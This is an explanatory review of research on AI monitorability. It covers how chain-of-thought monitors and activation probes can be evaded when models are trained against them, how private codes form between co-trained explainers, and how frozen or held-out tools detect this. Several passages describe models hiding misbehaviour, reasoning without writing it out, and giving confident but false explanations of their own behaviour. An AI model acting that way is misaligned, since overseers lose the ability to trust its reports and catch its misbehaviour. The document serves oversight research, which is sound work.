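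Hase and Potts measured success by the geometric mean of two rates: the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects and the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. The score is high only if both rates are high. They trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and tested it on other datasets as well.

| Dataset | Used in training | Before | After |
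|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | yes | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| ARC (science) | no | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| ETHICS (everyday morality) | no | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| MedQA (medicine) | no | 0.25 | 0.72 |

The improvement also carried over to new cues, where gpt-oss-120b reached 81% when trained with rewriting but levelled off at about 67% when trained with reinforcement learning on the same simulator's verdicts. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from an average of 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

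Cues that argue against an answer were much harder. For these, the score of a larger model, Qwen3-235B, rose only from 53% to 57%, even though the method worked perfectly on the training examples. When another model generated the alternative questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of the four datasets, it rose because the model's answers had become easier to guess, not because its reasoning had become more informative.

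Hase and Potts suggest that a model may not know what to explain when the alternative question could differ from the original in almost any way. In another experiment, they left the cue out of the original question and put it in the alternative one. The trained model mentioned possible cues in advance, but had to guess which one would appear.

These tests cover new cues and datasets, but they are scored by the same simulator used in training, so they don't show whether the reasoning would help another simulator or a person as much. The doughnut example is easy for anyone to follow, which suggests that at least some of the benefit would carry over.

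### Other readers

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained language models to explain their own unusual behaviour, then compared five simulators as readers of those explanations. The simulators ranged from the small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's much stronger Opus 4.8. Each one predicted how the trained model would respond to changed versions of the prompt, with and without the explanation.

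Before training, the explanations did not improve the simulators' predictions. After training, they helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones worse. The trained models' explanations of what would change their behaviour were confident and specific but often wrong. Strong simulators may have done worse because they could already predict well from the transcript alone, and the false explanations misled them. A test with only a weak simulator would have made the training look successful.

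Penalising a model for misbehaviour that shows in its reasoning can also lead it to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, therefore train without a monitor. Their method rewards reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, which measures how much the reasoning C reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

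Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a yes-or-no output with both answers equally likely, H(Y) is 1 bit. If the reasoning settles the answer, H(Y | C) is 0, so the mutual information is also 1 bit.

A private code could also provide the full 1 bit, so this quantity alone does not rule one out. The evidence against such a code comes from monitors that were not used in the training. Bakker and Anwar tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case because of training against a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. For models whose reasoning had not become less informative, probes and monitors that read the reasoning both became better at predicting unsafe responses.

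### Monitoring written reasoning in late 2026

Developers already use written reasoning to oversee models at work. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that monitors did better when they read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were poor at controlling their written reasoning on request and became worse at it with more post-training. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning may also struggle to hide things from a monitor.

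Later findings are less encouraging. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Base models that predicted text better could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

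In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its pre-release tests of models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

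Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

If a model can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning, that limits what any verifier can achieve by reading its text. A solution can be clear and correct but leave out the computation that produced the answer. This matters little for checking maths, because a reader can check a proof without knowing how the model found it, but it matters much more for a monitor looking for the reasons behind an action. Retraining the monitor on more text can't recover reasons that the model never wrote down. Better pretraining can widen the gap between what a model computes and what it writes even if nobody trains the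 model against a monitor, much as ordinary fine-tuning made some frozen harmfulness probes miss requests that they used to catch.

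## Detecting mutual adaptation with a frozen reference tool

Researchers can use a frozen reference tool to check whether a model has improved or has only adapted to its co-trained tool. They fit the reference tool before training starts, keep it out of the training loop, and apply it unchanged to the finished model. Representation drift can also change the reference tool's results, so researchers need to compare them with a few other measurements.

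### Five readings

Before training, researchers save a copy of the model, a reference tool fitted to that copy, and a labelled test set. They should fit the reference tool separately from the co-trained tool, because the starting version of the co-trained tool shapes the first steps of training.

After training, the new model answers the test prompts, and the researchers take five readings of its answers:

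1. Run the co-trained tool on the new model's activations.
2. Run the frozen tool on the same activations.
3. Feed the same answers to the old model and run the frozen tool on the old model's activations.
4. Fit a fresh tool to the new model, using labels from outside the loop, and run it on the answers.
5. Have people judge the answers, or use an automatic check that played no part in training.

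Running the frozen tool on both models keeps the tool and the text the same, so any difference in the tool's output comes from the activations. RLFR made a similar comparison by selecting interventions with each model's activations. The fresh tool shows whether a tool of its type can still get the information.

Running every tool on the saved test set also helps, because the share of answers a tool flags is hard to interpret without its error rates. AUC alone is not enough, since a uniform shift in scores can stop a tool from flagging answers without changing its AUC.

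The table shows the pattern to expect in each case. "Few" and "many" refer to how many answers a reading counts as bad. Every case assumes a model that gave many bad answers before training. For an explainer, a bad answer is a rationale that leads the reader to the wrong label.

| Co-trained tool | Frozen tool, new model | Frozen tool, old model | Fresh tool | Outside judgement | Likely diagnosis |
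|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| few | few | few | few | few | real improvement |
| few | out of line with the rest | few | few | few | real improvement, with drift |
| few | many | many | many | many | private code |
| few | few | few | few | many | shared blind spot |

Real improvement and a shared blind spot produce the same four tool readings, so only an outside judgement can tell them apart. Drift can also occur without improvement. In that case, every reading stays at "many" except the frozen tool's reading of the new model.

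### A case in numbers

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are harmful before training. On labelled examples, the frozen probe flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. If a share h of the answers is harmful, it should flag

0.9h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.1 + 0.8h

of them, which is 42% at the start. After training, the new model writes 1,000 answers. The co-trained probe flags 17%, the frozen probe 8% on the new model and 19% on the old one, and a fresh probe 18%. Human judges find that 10% are harmful.

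If the co-trained and fresh probes have the same error rates, a model with 10% harmful answers should have 18% of its answers flagged. Three of the probe readings are within about one point of that, which is roughly the sampling error, so the improvement is probably real. The exception is the frozen probe on the new model, which flags only 8%. It should flag 10% even if every answer were harmless, so the new model's activations must have moved relative to the probe's threshold.

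The diagnosis would be different if the judges had found 40% harmful answers. The probes should then have flagged 42%, and their low readings would point to a shared blind spot. If, in that case, every probe except the co-trained one had flagged about 42%, the likely cause would be a private code.

### Replacing one half of a trained pair

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for private codes by swapping in an independent reader. The experiments train two networks together while the model they describe stays fixed. The verbaliser turns one of the model's activations into a written description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from it. An accurate reconstruction counts as evidence that the description is faithful.

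The test texts were stories and marketplace scenes made by filling slots in a template, so the truth of every claim was known. Dingeto changed one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor relied on wording that was false. In one case, the false wording described a slot whose value appeared in the text only after the point where the activation was taken, so the activation could not have contained it.

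A second reconstructor, trained without the pair's descriptions, relied far less on the coded wording. The share of claims in those slots that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims still affected the reconstruction, which suggests that the new reconstructor wasn't just worse at reading. Training it on differently phrased descriptions gave nearly the same result. But template sentences are much simpler than free text, so the experiment doesn't show how common such codes are in real explanations.

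A fresh tool can also show that a co-trained one has learned nothing. In another experiment, Dingeto trained a small language model together with linear classifiers that predicted which of 512 words had appeared in the recent text. The classifiers' loss fell, but fresh probes could not decode the words from the activations. Most of the words were rare, so the classifiers could reach a low loss by always predicting "absent". When Dingeto gave the rare cases more weight, fresh probes decoded the words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99.

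### EVAL-X

The clearest example of a held-out reader for explainers is EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021. It is an evaluator network with parameters η that learns to predict the label y from random parts of the input x. Training maximises

E over (x, y) and r of log q_η(y | m(x, r))

where r keeps each feature with probability one half, m blanks out the rest, and q_η is the probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label. Like the predictor in REAL-X, the evaluator trains only on random selections, so it can't learn a code from an explainer's choices.

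To test an explainer, researchers give its selections to the evaluator and compare the evaluator's accuracy with that of the explainer's own predictor. If the evaluator is much less accurate, that suggests the predictor relied on a code in the selections. The evaluator takes pixels or words as input instead of activations, so representation drift does not affect it.

The table gives results on handwritten digits. L2X selected one pixel per image in the experiment described earlier. INVASE, another jointly trained method, has a penalty for each pixel it selects. BASE-X is a jointly trained version of REAL-X.

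| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

On chest X-rays, the three jointly trained methods fell from at least 73% to between 52% and 54%, where guessing gives about 50%.

The INVASE result is harder to interpret than the L2X result. INVASE selected mostly the same pixels for every digit. A constant selection can't carry a code, but small differences between the selections may have carried one. EVAL-X may instead be inaccurate on selections unlike the random ones it trained on. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained for each subset of features and found similar performance, which makes such inaccuracy less likely but doesn't rule it out for images.

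The comparison also favours REAL-X, because its predictor trains on the same objective as EVAL-X. The evidence from the radiologists, who preferred REAL-X's explanations, is more independent.

An older evaluation method, ROAR, retrains a network on inputs altered according to the explainer's selections. Jethani and colleagues point out that the retrained network can learn the code and so fail to expose it. A fresh tool in the five-reading test could fail in the same way if researchers trained it on the pair's explanations, so its training data has to come from elsewhere.

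### Explanations built from the predicted label

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed that explanations can score well on EVAL-X without describing how the model reached its prediction. Its method takes only the predicted label for a film review from the model, then selects the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data.

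The model was 92.5% accurate. EVAL-X was 61.5% accurate with one selected word, 83.7% with ten, and 92.4% with 100. Hsia and colleagues count a drop of more than 10% as detection, so EVAL-X did not detect the method at ten words or more. However, the ten-word result is close to the cutoff and varied by about five points between evaluators that differed only in their random seed.

How serious this is depends on what EVAL-X is used for. If the method selects "awful" from a negative review, a human reader would agree that the word is evidence of a negative review, unlike a comma that signals "negative" only because the models adapted to each other during training. But the method would select the same word even if the model had based its prediction on something else. EVAL-X measures whether the selected words support the label, so a high score does not show that the model used them.

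### Detecting what the selection gives away

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) formalize the problem in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. They call an explanation encoding if the choice of features gives information about the label beyond what the features' values give. An evaluation method is a weak detector if it gives its best possible score only to non-encoding explanations, and a strong detector if it ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one, and that ROAR is neither.

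The paper illustrates the difference with three fair coin flips, *a*, *b* and *c*, each with value 0 or 1. The label equals *a* in 90% of cases when *c* is 1, and equals *b* in 90% of cases when *c* is 0. An explainer could show *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0 without ever showing *c*, much as the explainer in the chest-pain example left out the troponin result.

Averaged over both values of c, a matches the label 70% of the time, so a perfect EVAL-X evaluator gives 70% to that prediction. The hidden-c explainer's prediction is right 90% of the time, for a score of

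0.9 · ln 0.7 + 0.1 · ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44

The table compares this with two explainers that don't encode. Higher scores are better.

| What the explainer shows | EVAL-X score | EVAL-X accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b it points to | −0.33 | 90% |
| Only a or b, chosen using c | −0.44 | 90% |
| Always a | −0.61 | 70% |

The complete explanation gets the best score, as weak detection requires, but the explainer that hides c scores higher than the one that always shows a. Accuracy can't distinguish the complete explanation from the one that hides c.

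This may help explain a result from Jethani and colleagues' synthetic data. In one dataset, L2X left out the deciding feature in about three quarters of cases, yet accuracy rose slightly under EVAL-X, from 67.1% to 68.4%. A drop in accuracy is therefore good evidence of a code, but finding no drop does little to rule one out.

Puli and colleagues propose a stronger test, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is α times the mutual information between the label and the choice of features, given the features' values. In the coin example, this information is about 0.10 when c stays hidden. With α = 20, the value they used in their experiments, the score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5. The explainer that always shows a has no penalty, so its score stays at −0.61.

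STRIPE-X also addresses part of Hsia and colleagues' objection. On pictures of cats and dogs, Puli and colleagues tested explanations that selected whichever part of the image best supported the predicted label. These explanations scored −0.41 under EVAL-X, better than the −0.61 of a fixed selection that did not encode, but −1.30 under STRIPE-X. However, the penalty requires training additional classifiers, and a large α multiplies their errors, so an explanation that does not encode could score badly by mistake.

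The same paper weakens the case for REAL-X. In a simulation where REAL-X could select only one feature, it hid the deciding feature on at least 80% of inputs. When it could select only one of four image patches, it did so on the whole dataset. This happened because, with only one feature allowed, hiding c scores better than any explanation that doesn't encode, as in the coin example. A hidden code between the two networks was not the cause, since the predictor had never learned from the selections.

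Puli and colleagues also tested explanations written by the language model Llama 3. They gave it reviews that described someone's day with one adjective and a film with another, and some reviews ended by telling the reader to swap the two. They asked Llama 3 to judge the film and list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the right adjective but left out the ending that determined which adjective applied.

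### Drift and the control model

A frozen tool that reads activations can become outdated, unlike EVAL-X. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often this happens when no inspection tool is used in training. The study fitted linear probes to two language models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and applied the same probes unchanged after twelve kinds of update. This gave 2,520 tests across layers, topics and random seeds.

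Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 1% to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters lowered it that much in 43% of tests, and in 54% when the adapters were trained on a quantized model. A drop of 0.05 after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to evade a tool.

The risk varied widely by topic. Large drops occurred in 57% of tests for probes that detect personal information, 36% for harmfulness and 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. The 2,520 tests are not fully independent, because many reused the same few adapters with different layers and probe seeds. Rates for other models and training methods could be quite different.

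A control model helps separate ordinary drift from drift that the tool caused. Researchers train a second copy of the original model in the same way but without the tool's term in the loss, then run the frozen tool on both copies. Suppose the tool's AUC was 0.90 before training, and is now 0.84 on the control and 0.78 on the model trained with the tool. Ordinary drift accounts for 0.06 of the drop, and training with the tool accounts for the other 0.06. The control has to use the same topic and layer, because the amount of drift depends heavily on both. Training more than one control also helps show how much drift varies between runs. The coding run in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* is an example of a control, because its training didn't use a probe.

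A control is harder to design when the tool supplies the whole training signal. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, removing the probe would leave only the penalty for changing the model, so the control would hardly change. A better control would reach a similar level of safety without the probe. The paper also reports training Mistral on pairs of harmful and harmless answers, with no probe. With 5,000 pairs, this gave a similar trade-off between safety and usefulness, so such a model could serve as the control.

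Researchers can also correct the frozen tool for drift. They run the old and new models on the same texts and fit a linear map, with a constant shift, from the new activations to the old ones, which requires no labels. Duan tested this repair on a smaller set of cases, and it restored all 111 probes that needed it. Dingeto found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, and that such a map restored them in all nine cases tested.

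A corrected tool is no longer strictly frozen, because researchers have fitted the map to the new model. The map could also cancel a shift that arose because training pushed against the tool, which would hide the effect the test is meant to detect. Researchers should therefore report the reading both with and without the correction. If they fit the map on ordinary text, a change that affects only harmful text would probably remain visible.

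Neither a correction nor a refit can recover information that the model no longer encodes. In one of Dingeto's experiments, training moved the model's activations towards their own reconstructions, and both old and new probes lost accuracy. If fresh tools do well on the control but badly on the trained model, training has either removed the information or changed it to a form those tools can't detect.

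### References that share the training tool's errors

A reference tool can stay out of the loop and still make the same mistakes as the tool inside it. Suppose each tool misses a share m of bad answers, and r is the correlation between their misses. Both tools then miss

m² + r · m(1 − m)

of the bad answers. If m is 10%, the pair misses 1% when the errors are independent, 5.5% when r is 0.5, and 10% when the errors are identical. In the last case the reference adds nothing.

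Image generation offers a well-measured example. Researchers often compare generators by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pass real and generated images through the classifier, record 2,048 features for each image, and compute

|μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where μ and Σ are the means and covariances of the features for real (r) and generated (g) images, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. A lower distance is supposed to mean better images.

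Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues showed in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) that this distance (FID) can fall sharply without a visible improvement in the images. They generated 250,000 faces and drew 50,000 from them, with sampling weights chosen to minimise FID. The generator stayed the same, and faces with high and low weights looked about equally good. They then measured the same selection with features from three other networks.

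| Features used for the distance | How the network was trained | Fall in the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 (standard FID) | to classify ImageNet | 66.4% |
| ResNet-50 | to classify ImageNet | 37.0% |
| SwAV | without class labels | 12.7% |
| CLIP | to match images with captions | 4.3% |

ResNet-50 had no part in the selection and has a different architecture, but it still showed more than half of the apparent gain. ImageNet has no category for people, so on faces the standard distance depends heavily on things like seat belts and bow ties, and another ImageNet classifier is sensitive to the same things. The CLIP distance barely changed. Insensitivity alone doesn't explain this, because the CLIP distance fell by about 40% in another comparison where the images did look better.

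The same problem can arise by accident. Projected FastGAN is a generator trained against a discriminator that uses ImageNet features. On faces, it can reach about the same FID as StyleGAN2, a generator trained without such features, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found more distortions in its images. StyleGAN2 also did better in an earlier study of human preferences and on the CLIP-based distance. Projected FastGAN was not trained on FID, but FID and the discriminator both rely on ImageNet features.

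A reference probe fitted to the same labels with a new random seed is unlikely to be enough. Hsia and colleagues found that explanations chosen to score well on copies of the EVAL-X evaluator trained with different seeds could also score well on the original. A better reference would use labels from another source, examples from another dataset, and a different kind of tool, such as one that reads text when the co-trained tool reads activations. Researchers can estimate r before training by comparing which labelled examples the two tools get wrong. That estimate may become too low once training favours answers that the co-trained tool misses, because the reference may miss some of them for the same reason.

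### How many examples the test needs

The readings also contain sampling error. For an AUC of A, measured on n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, a standard approximation for the standard error is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). At an AUC of 0.90, this gives about 0.023 with 100 examples per class, 0.014 with 250 and 0.007 with 1,000.

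A comparison of two readings includes the errors of both. With 100 examples per class and separate test sets, the standard error of the difference is about 0.032, so a drop of 0.05 could easily be chance. Researchers would need about 1,000 examples per class to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.90 to 0.87 at the 5% significance level. Using the same examples for both readings cancels some of the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, about 400 examples per class would be enough.

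*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested its fresh probes on 250 examples per class. For Mistral, the AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.85 after training against the tool with 16 tests. The two figures differ by about 1.3 standard errors if they are treated as separate samples. Readability therefore did not collapse, but the experiment can't rule out a modest loss.

Sampling error is worst for models that have become much safer, because they write few harmful answers. With 10 harmful and 90 harmless answers, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.066. Adding 900 harmless answers lowers it only to about 0.065, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 10 harmful ones. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, finding 100 harmful answers for the test requires generating and judging about 10,000 answers.

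## Whether inspection tools should be used in training at all

A developer who trains a model on an inspection tool's output may get a better-behaved model but lose the ability to inspect it with that tool. AI safety researchers have argued about this risk for years. The debate intensified in February 2026, when Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* set out the company's plan to guide training with interpretability, the study of what happens inside models.

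### The case against

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" produces partly better thoughts and partly bad ones that are harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule in 2025, which Steven Byrnes quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). Under the rule, developers may train on a model's output, but never on the method that produced it or on the tool they use to analyse that method, because they need the tool to find out when the model misbehaves. Mowshowitz calls breaking this rule "the most forbidden technique".

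The argument has four premises:

1. Every available tool misses some misbehaviour.
2. Training a model to satisfy a tool favours misbehaviour that the tool misses, as well as good behaviour.
3. The tool cannot show how much of that misbehaviour remains after training.
4. Developers need a working tool to check the finished model, and they may not have another.

Matt MacDermott gives an example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025). Suppose only 10% of a developer's training methods produce an aligned model, one with the intended goals. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but any misaligned model could pass after a tiny change. If the developer adds the test to the loss, misaligned models will probably learn to pass it without becoming aligned, so a model that passes still has only about a 10% chance of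 being aligned.

If the developer instead saves the test for the end, discards any model that fails and tries another method, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass, as do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones.

Screening is expensive because only 18% of models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six on average. It also requires a reasonable share of models to be aligned before screening. MacDermott accepts that if 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, screening raises the chance that the chosen model is aligned to 2%. A commenter added that training methods may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another helps little.

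### How much of the training goes into evasion

The 10% figure is based on the assumption that evading the test is trivial. Nanda argues that gradient descent usually finds the easiest solution, so a tool only has to be harder to break than good behaviour is to learn.

The pseudonymous author williawa gives a numerical example of this for reinforcement learning in *The future of aligning deep learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* (2026). In the example, 99% of the variation in a probe's score comes from whether the model is cheating, and 1% comes from changes that make the probe work worse. If both are equally easy to learn, training would reduce cheating 99 times as fast as it damages the probe.

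That ratio is only an illustration, and it would shrink as training reduced cheating. The variance from cheating is proportional to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when a model cheats in half its answers, and to about 0.01 when it cheats in 1% of them. If the other source of variation stays the same, the ratio falls from 99 to about 4. Evasion therefore makes up more of what training rewards as the remaining cheating becomes rarer and harder to find.

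### A reward that does not change what the tool reads

Byrnes thinks Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz are right about language models, unless tools become thorough enough to detect every bad thought, which he considers unlikely. But he believes the human brain does something similar without the obvious failure. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward must depend on what they believe.

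Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs when predictions fail and desires in response to reward. In a simplified version, beliefs about a plan are a list of activations b, desires are a list of weights d, and the plan's value is d · b. An inspection tool reads b and sets the reward, but the reward updates only d, so no gradient from the reward pushes b to mislead the tool.

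Byrnes added a correction on 13 February 2026. The belief part might already contain two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off a deception probe. If the system happens to try the other, the reward makes it more likely to try it again. The system could also reach such a plan gradually, through plans that are partly hidden. The design therefore still has the indirect pressure that a probe's score exerts in ordinary reinforcement learning. Byrnes now claims only that the reward would not directly create a hidden plan that the belief part did not already contain.

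RLFR's frozen copy offers similar protection, because the reward can't change the activations that the probe reads. In Byrnes's design, the belief part would keep learning, which would make the system more capable but expose the tool to representation drift.

Nobody has shown how to build this into a language model, where beliefs and desires are not stored separately. One commenter suggested gradient routing, which restricts chosen updates to chosen parameters, but did not know whether a model has separate parameters for desires, or whether it could be given them without performing worse. Byrnes also says that human sympathy is less reliable than it looks, because people can know that someone is suffering and still avoid feeling sympathy.

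### Whether behaviour is a safer target than internals

Nanda thinks the case against using inspection tools in training involves a double standard. All training optimises some proxy for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept outputs as a proxy but forbid internals. Internals might also reveal things that outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched.

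Nanda defends research on using inspection tools in training, but not their immediate use in frontier models, because he doesn't know whether that would do more good than harm. He also expects companies to avoid it for now because changing their training systems would be painful. Commenters disputed the difficulty, and one estimated that the work would take a few days at most. Nanda conceded that adding a probe's score to the reward would be only "fairly annoying". If so, engineering difficulty would do little to delay deployment, and a method that made models more useful could spread quickly.

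Bronson Schoen replied to Nanda that the real issue is whether developers still have a held-out detector. Developers who train on behaviour can still check the written reasoning and then the activations, but once they train on activations, they have nothing further upstream to check. An absence of visible misbehaviour may then only mean that the model has hidden it.

The charge of a double standard also doesn't apply to every opponent. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) points out that the researcher John Wentworth objects even to training on human ratings of outputs, because that also rewards bad behaviour that looks good. He would rather understand models well enough to write the intended goal into them directly, which nobody can yet do.

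Nanda's other reply is that the tools may not be worth protecting. He does not trust any existing lie detector, and he regards Anthropic's use of interpretability in its pre-release reports as experimental. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give this some support in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, arguing that interpretability can serve as evaluation only if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and that many current claims do not meet this standard. In one case they cite, researchers used chat data to find a feature that tracked refusals, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. However, a tool that is too unreliable to check a finished model is also a poor guide for training one.

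### The dispute over Goodfire

In Goodfire's essay, co-founder Tom McGrath describes a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on this text teaches both habits. Goodfire wants to use a sparse autoencoder to split the update into labelled parts, so that a developer can keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate talk. Deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails, because the model learns to talk like a pirate in another way. McGrath therefore favours methods that do not "fight backprop", the procedure that computes gradients, and says some have held up in the company's experiments so far.

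In *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), a commenter objected that selection pressure would move into the parts of the model that researchers don't know about or don't fully understand. Critics also defend the routine that McGrath calls guess-and-check and wants to replace, in which developers train a model, evaluate it and adjust the next attempt. They consider it a safeguard because nothing in the training has made the model's internals look good.

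McGrath accepts that using interpretability in training could spoil it as an independent test. He suggests training with tools that take little compute to run, such as sparse autoencoders, and reserving more compute-intensive ones, such as AI agents that spend a long time investigating a model, for testing. But he notes that the most successful tools so far rely on the same assumption about how models represent information, which limits how different the training and testing tools can be.

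Goodfire's business model adds to the suspicion. In *TheManxLoiner's Shortform*, an online discussion thread, a critic described Goodfire's "whole value proposition" as measuring misalignment and then training against the measurement. McGrath replied that he would endorse this in a frontier training run only with a strong solution for keeping training and testing separate. In a comment on Nanda's post, another critic could not see how investors expected more than $1.2 billion in future profits unless Goodfire helped to train frontier models. Nanda thought that a frontier lab would rather redo the research itself than pay much for it, and that companies adapting open models were more likely customers.

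Both sides of this exchange want a held-out test before anyone uses the method on a frontier model. But McGrath's condition applies only to Goodfire. If Nanda is right that labs could reproduce the work themselves, Goodfire's published results may matter more than its choice of customers.

### How correlated the tools are

In a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that there is no strong principled distinction between training on behaviour and training on reasoning. But he insisted on holding out some test and never training on "anything remotely similar to it".

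A literature review from July 2026 builds on this comment. It concludes that training on internals can be reasonable if developers keep some measures out of training and know how closely those resemble the ones they train on. Training on one tool might also break another, or the two might have had the same blind spots from the start. According to the review, probes are safer to train on than monitors of written reasoning. Developers can hold back probes fitted to other data or other layers, but if a model stops writing down part of its reasoning, no monitor of the text can recover it.

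Adding a second test, B, to MacDermott's example shows why correlation matters. B has the same error rates as the original test, A. Training on A makes every model pass A, whether or not it makes more models aligned. The table gives the chance that a model is aligned if it passes every test, with the average number of models the developer has to train in brackets.

| Use of test A | B's errors are independent of A's | B makes the same errors as A |
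|---|---|---|
| Train on A, which raises the aligned share to 40% | 86% (2.4) | 40% (1) |
| Train on A, which leaves the aligned share at 10% | 50% (5.6) | 10% (1) |
| Keep A back and screen with both | 90% (11) | 50% (5.6) |

If the errors are independent and training on A works, the developer loses four percentage points of confidence but trains far fewer models. If B makes the same errors as A, training on A is worse than holding it in reserve, even if it quadruples the share of aligned models. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, reaches the compatible conclusion that some measures are better held in reserve and others better used in training.

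Researchers could measure this correlation by giving copies of a model a known bad habit, training each copy against a different tool, and recording which of the other tools still detect the habit. If other kinds of tools still worked, opponents would have less reason to treat all training on internals alike. If the tools failed together, Nanda could no longer rely on his hope that non-linear probes, or language models that answer questions about activations, would still work when linear probes fail.

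### Whether developers can replace a used tool

A commenter challenged Nanda's view that repeatedly refitting probes makes a model hard to probe. The commenter said that the model may improve, that it may change its representations so that the old probe fails but a new one works, or that it may change them so that no new probe works. In the second case, the commenter argued, there is no particular reason to expect the next change to be worse. Nanda answered that each refit adds pressure against "the property of being probeable".

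The harmfulness experiments favour the commenter's view so far, since fresh probes still worked after 50 rounds of refitting. A better test would use longer runs and try fresh probes on the trained models' own answers. If fresh probes became steadily less accurate on the trained models but not on control models, that would support Nanda's worry. Stable results over thousands of refits would be strong evidence against it.

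*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes limiting the damage by training against the tool only once, as the last step, and running the evaluations on the version from before that step. The tool would still be intact for those evaluations, but the evaluations could not show what the last step had changed. Developers would also have to avoid further training, because in the harmfulness experiments it undid the safety gains even though the new data was harmless.

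### Whether developers will keep a reserve

Schoen mainly worries about incentives. He expects companies to use any helpful method until someone proves that it hides misbehaviour, which he considers the wrong burden of proof. Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily show such hiding, but would also have to show that the damaged tool had mattered.

There is some evidence for Schoen's view. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Anthropic repeatedly trained on its models' written reasoning by accident. A company can therefore lose an inspection tool it was holding in reserve without deciding to give it up.

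The same post suggests that developers with enough different detectors might safely train on all of them, but also says that holding some back may be very important. A commenter objected that held-out tests are standard in machine learning and that giving them up would be a desperate measure. The post's author replied that parents rarely leave some good behaviour untaught just so they can test a child on it, but admitted that the comparison was an imperfect argument.

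Kokotajlo considered written reasoning the best candidate to hold in reserve. AISI later found that written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, which weakens that option and makes tools for reading activations more valuable if they have not been used in training.

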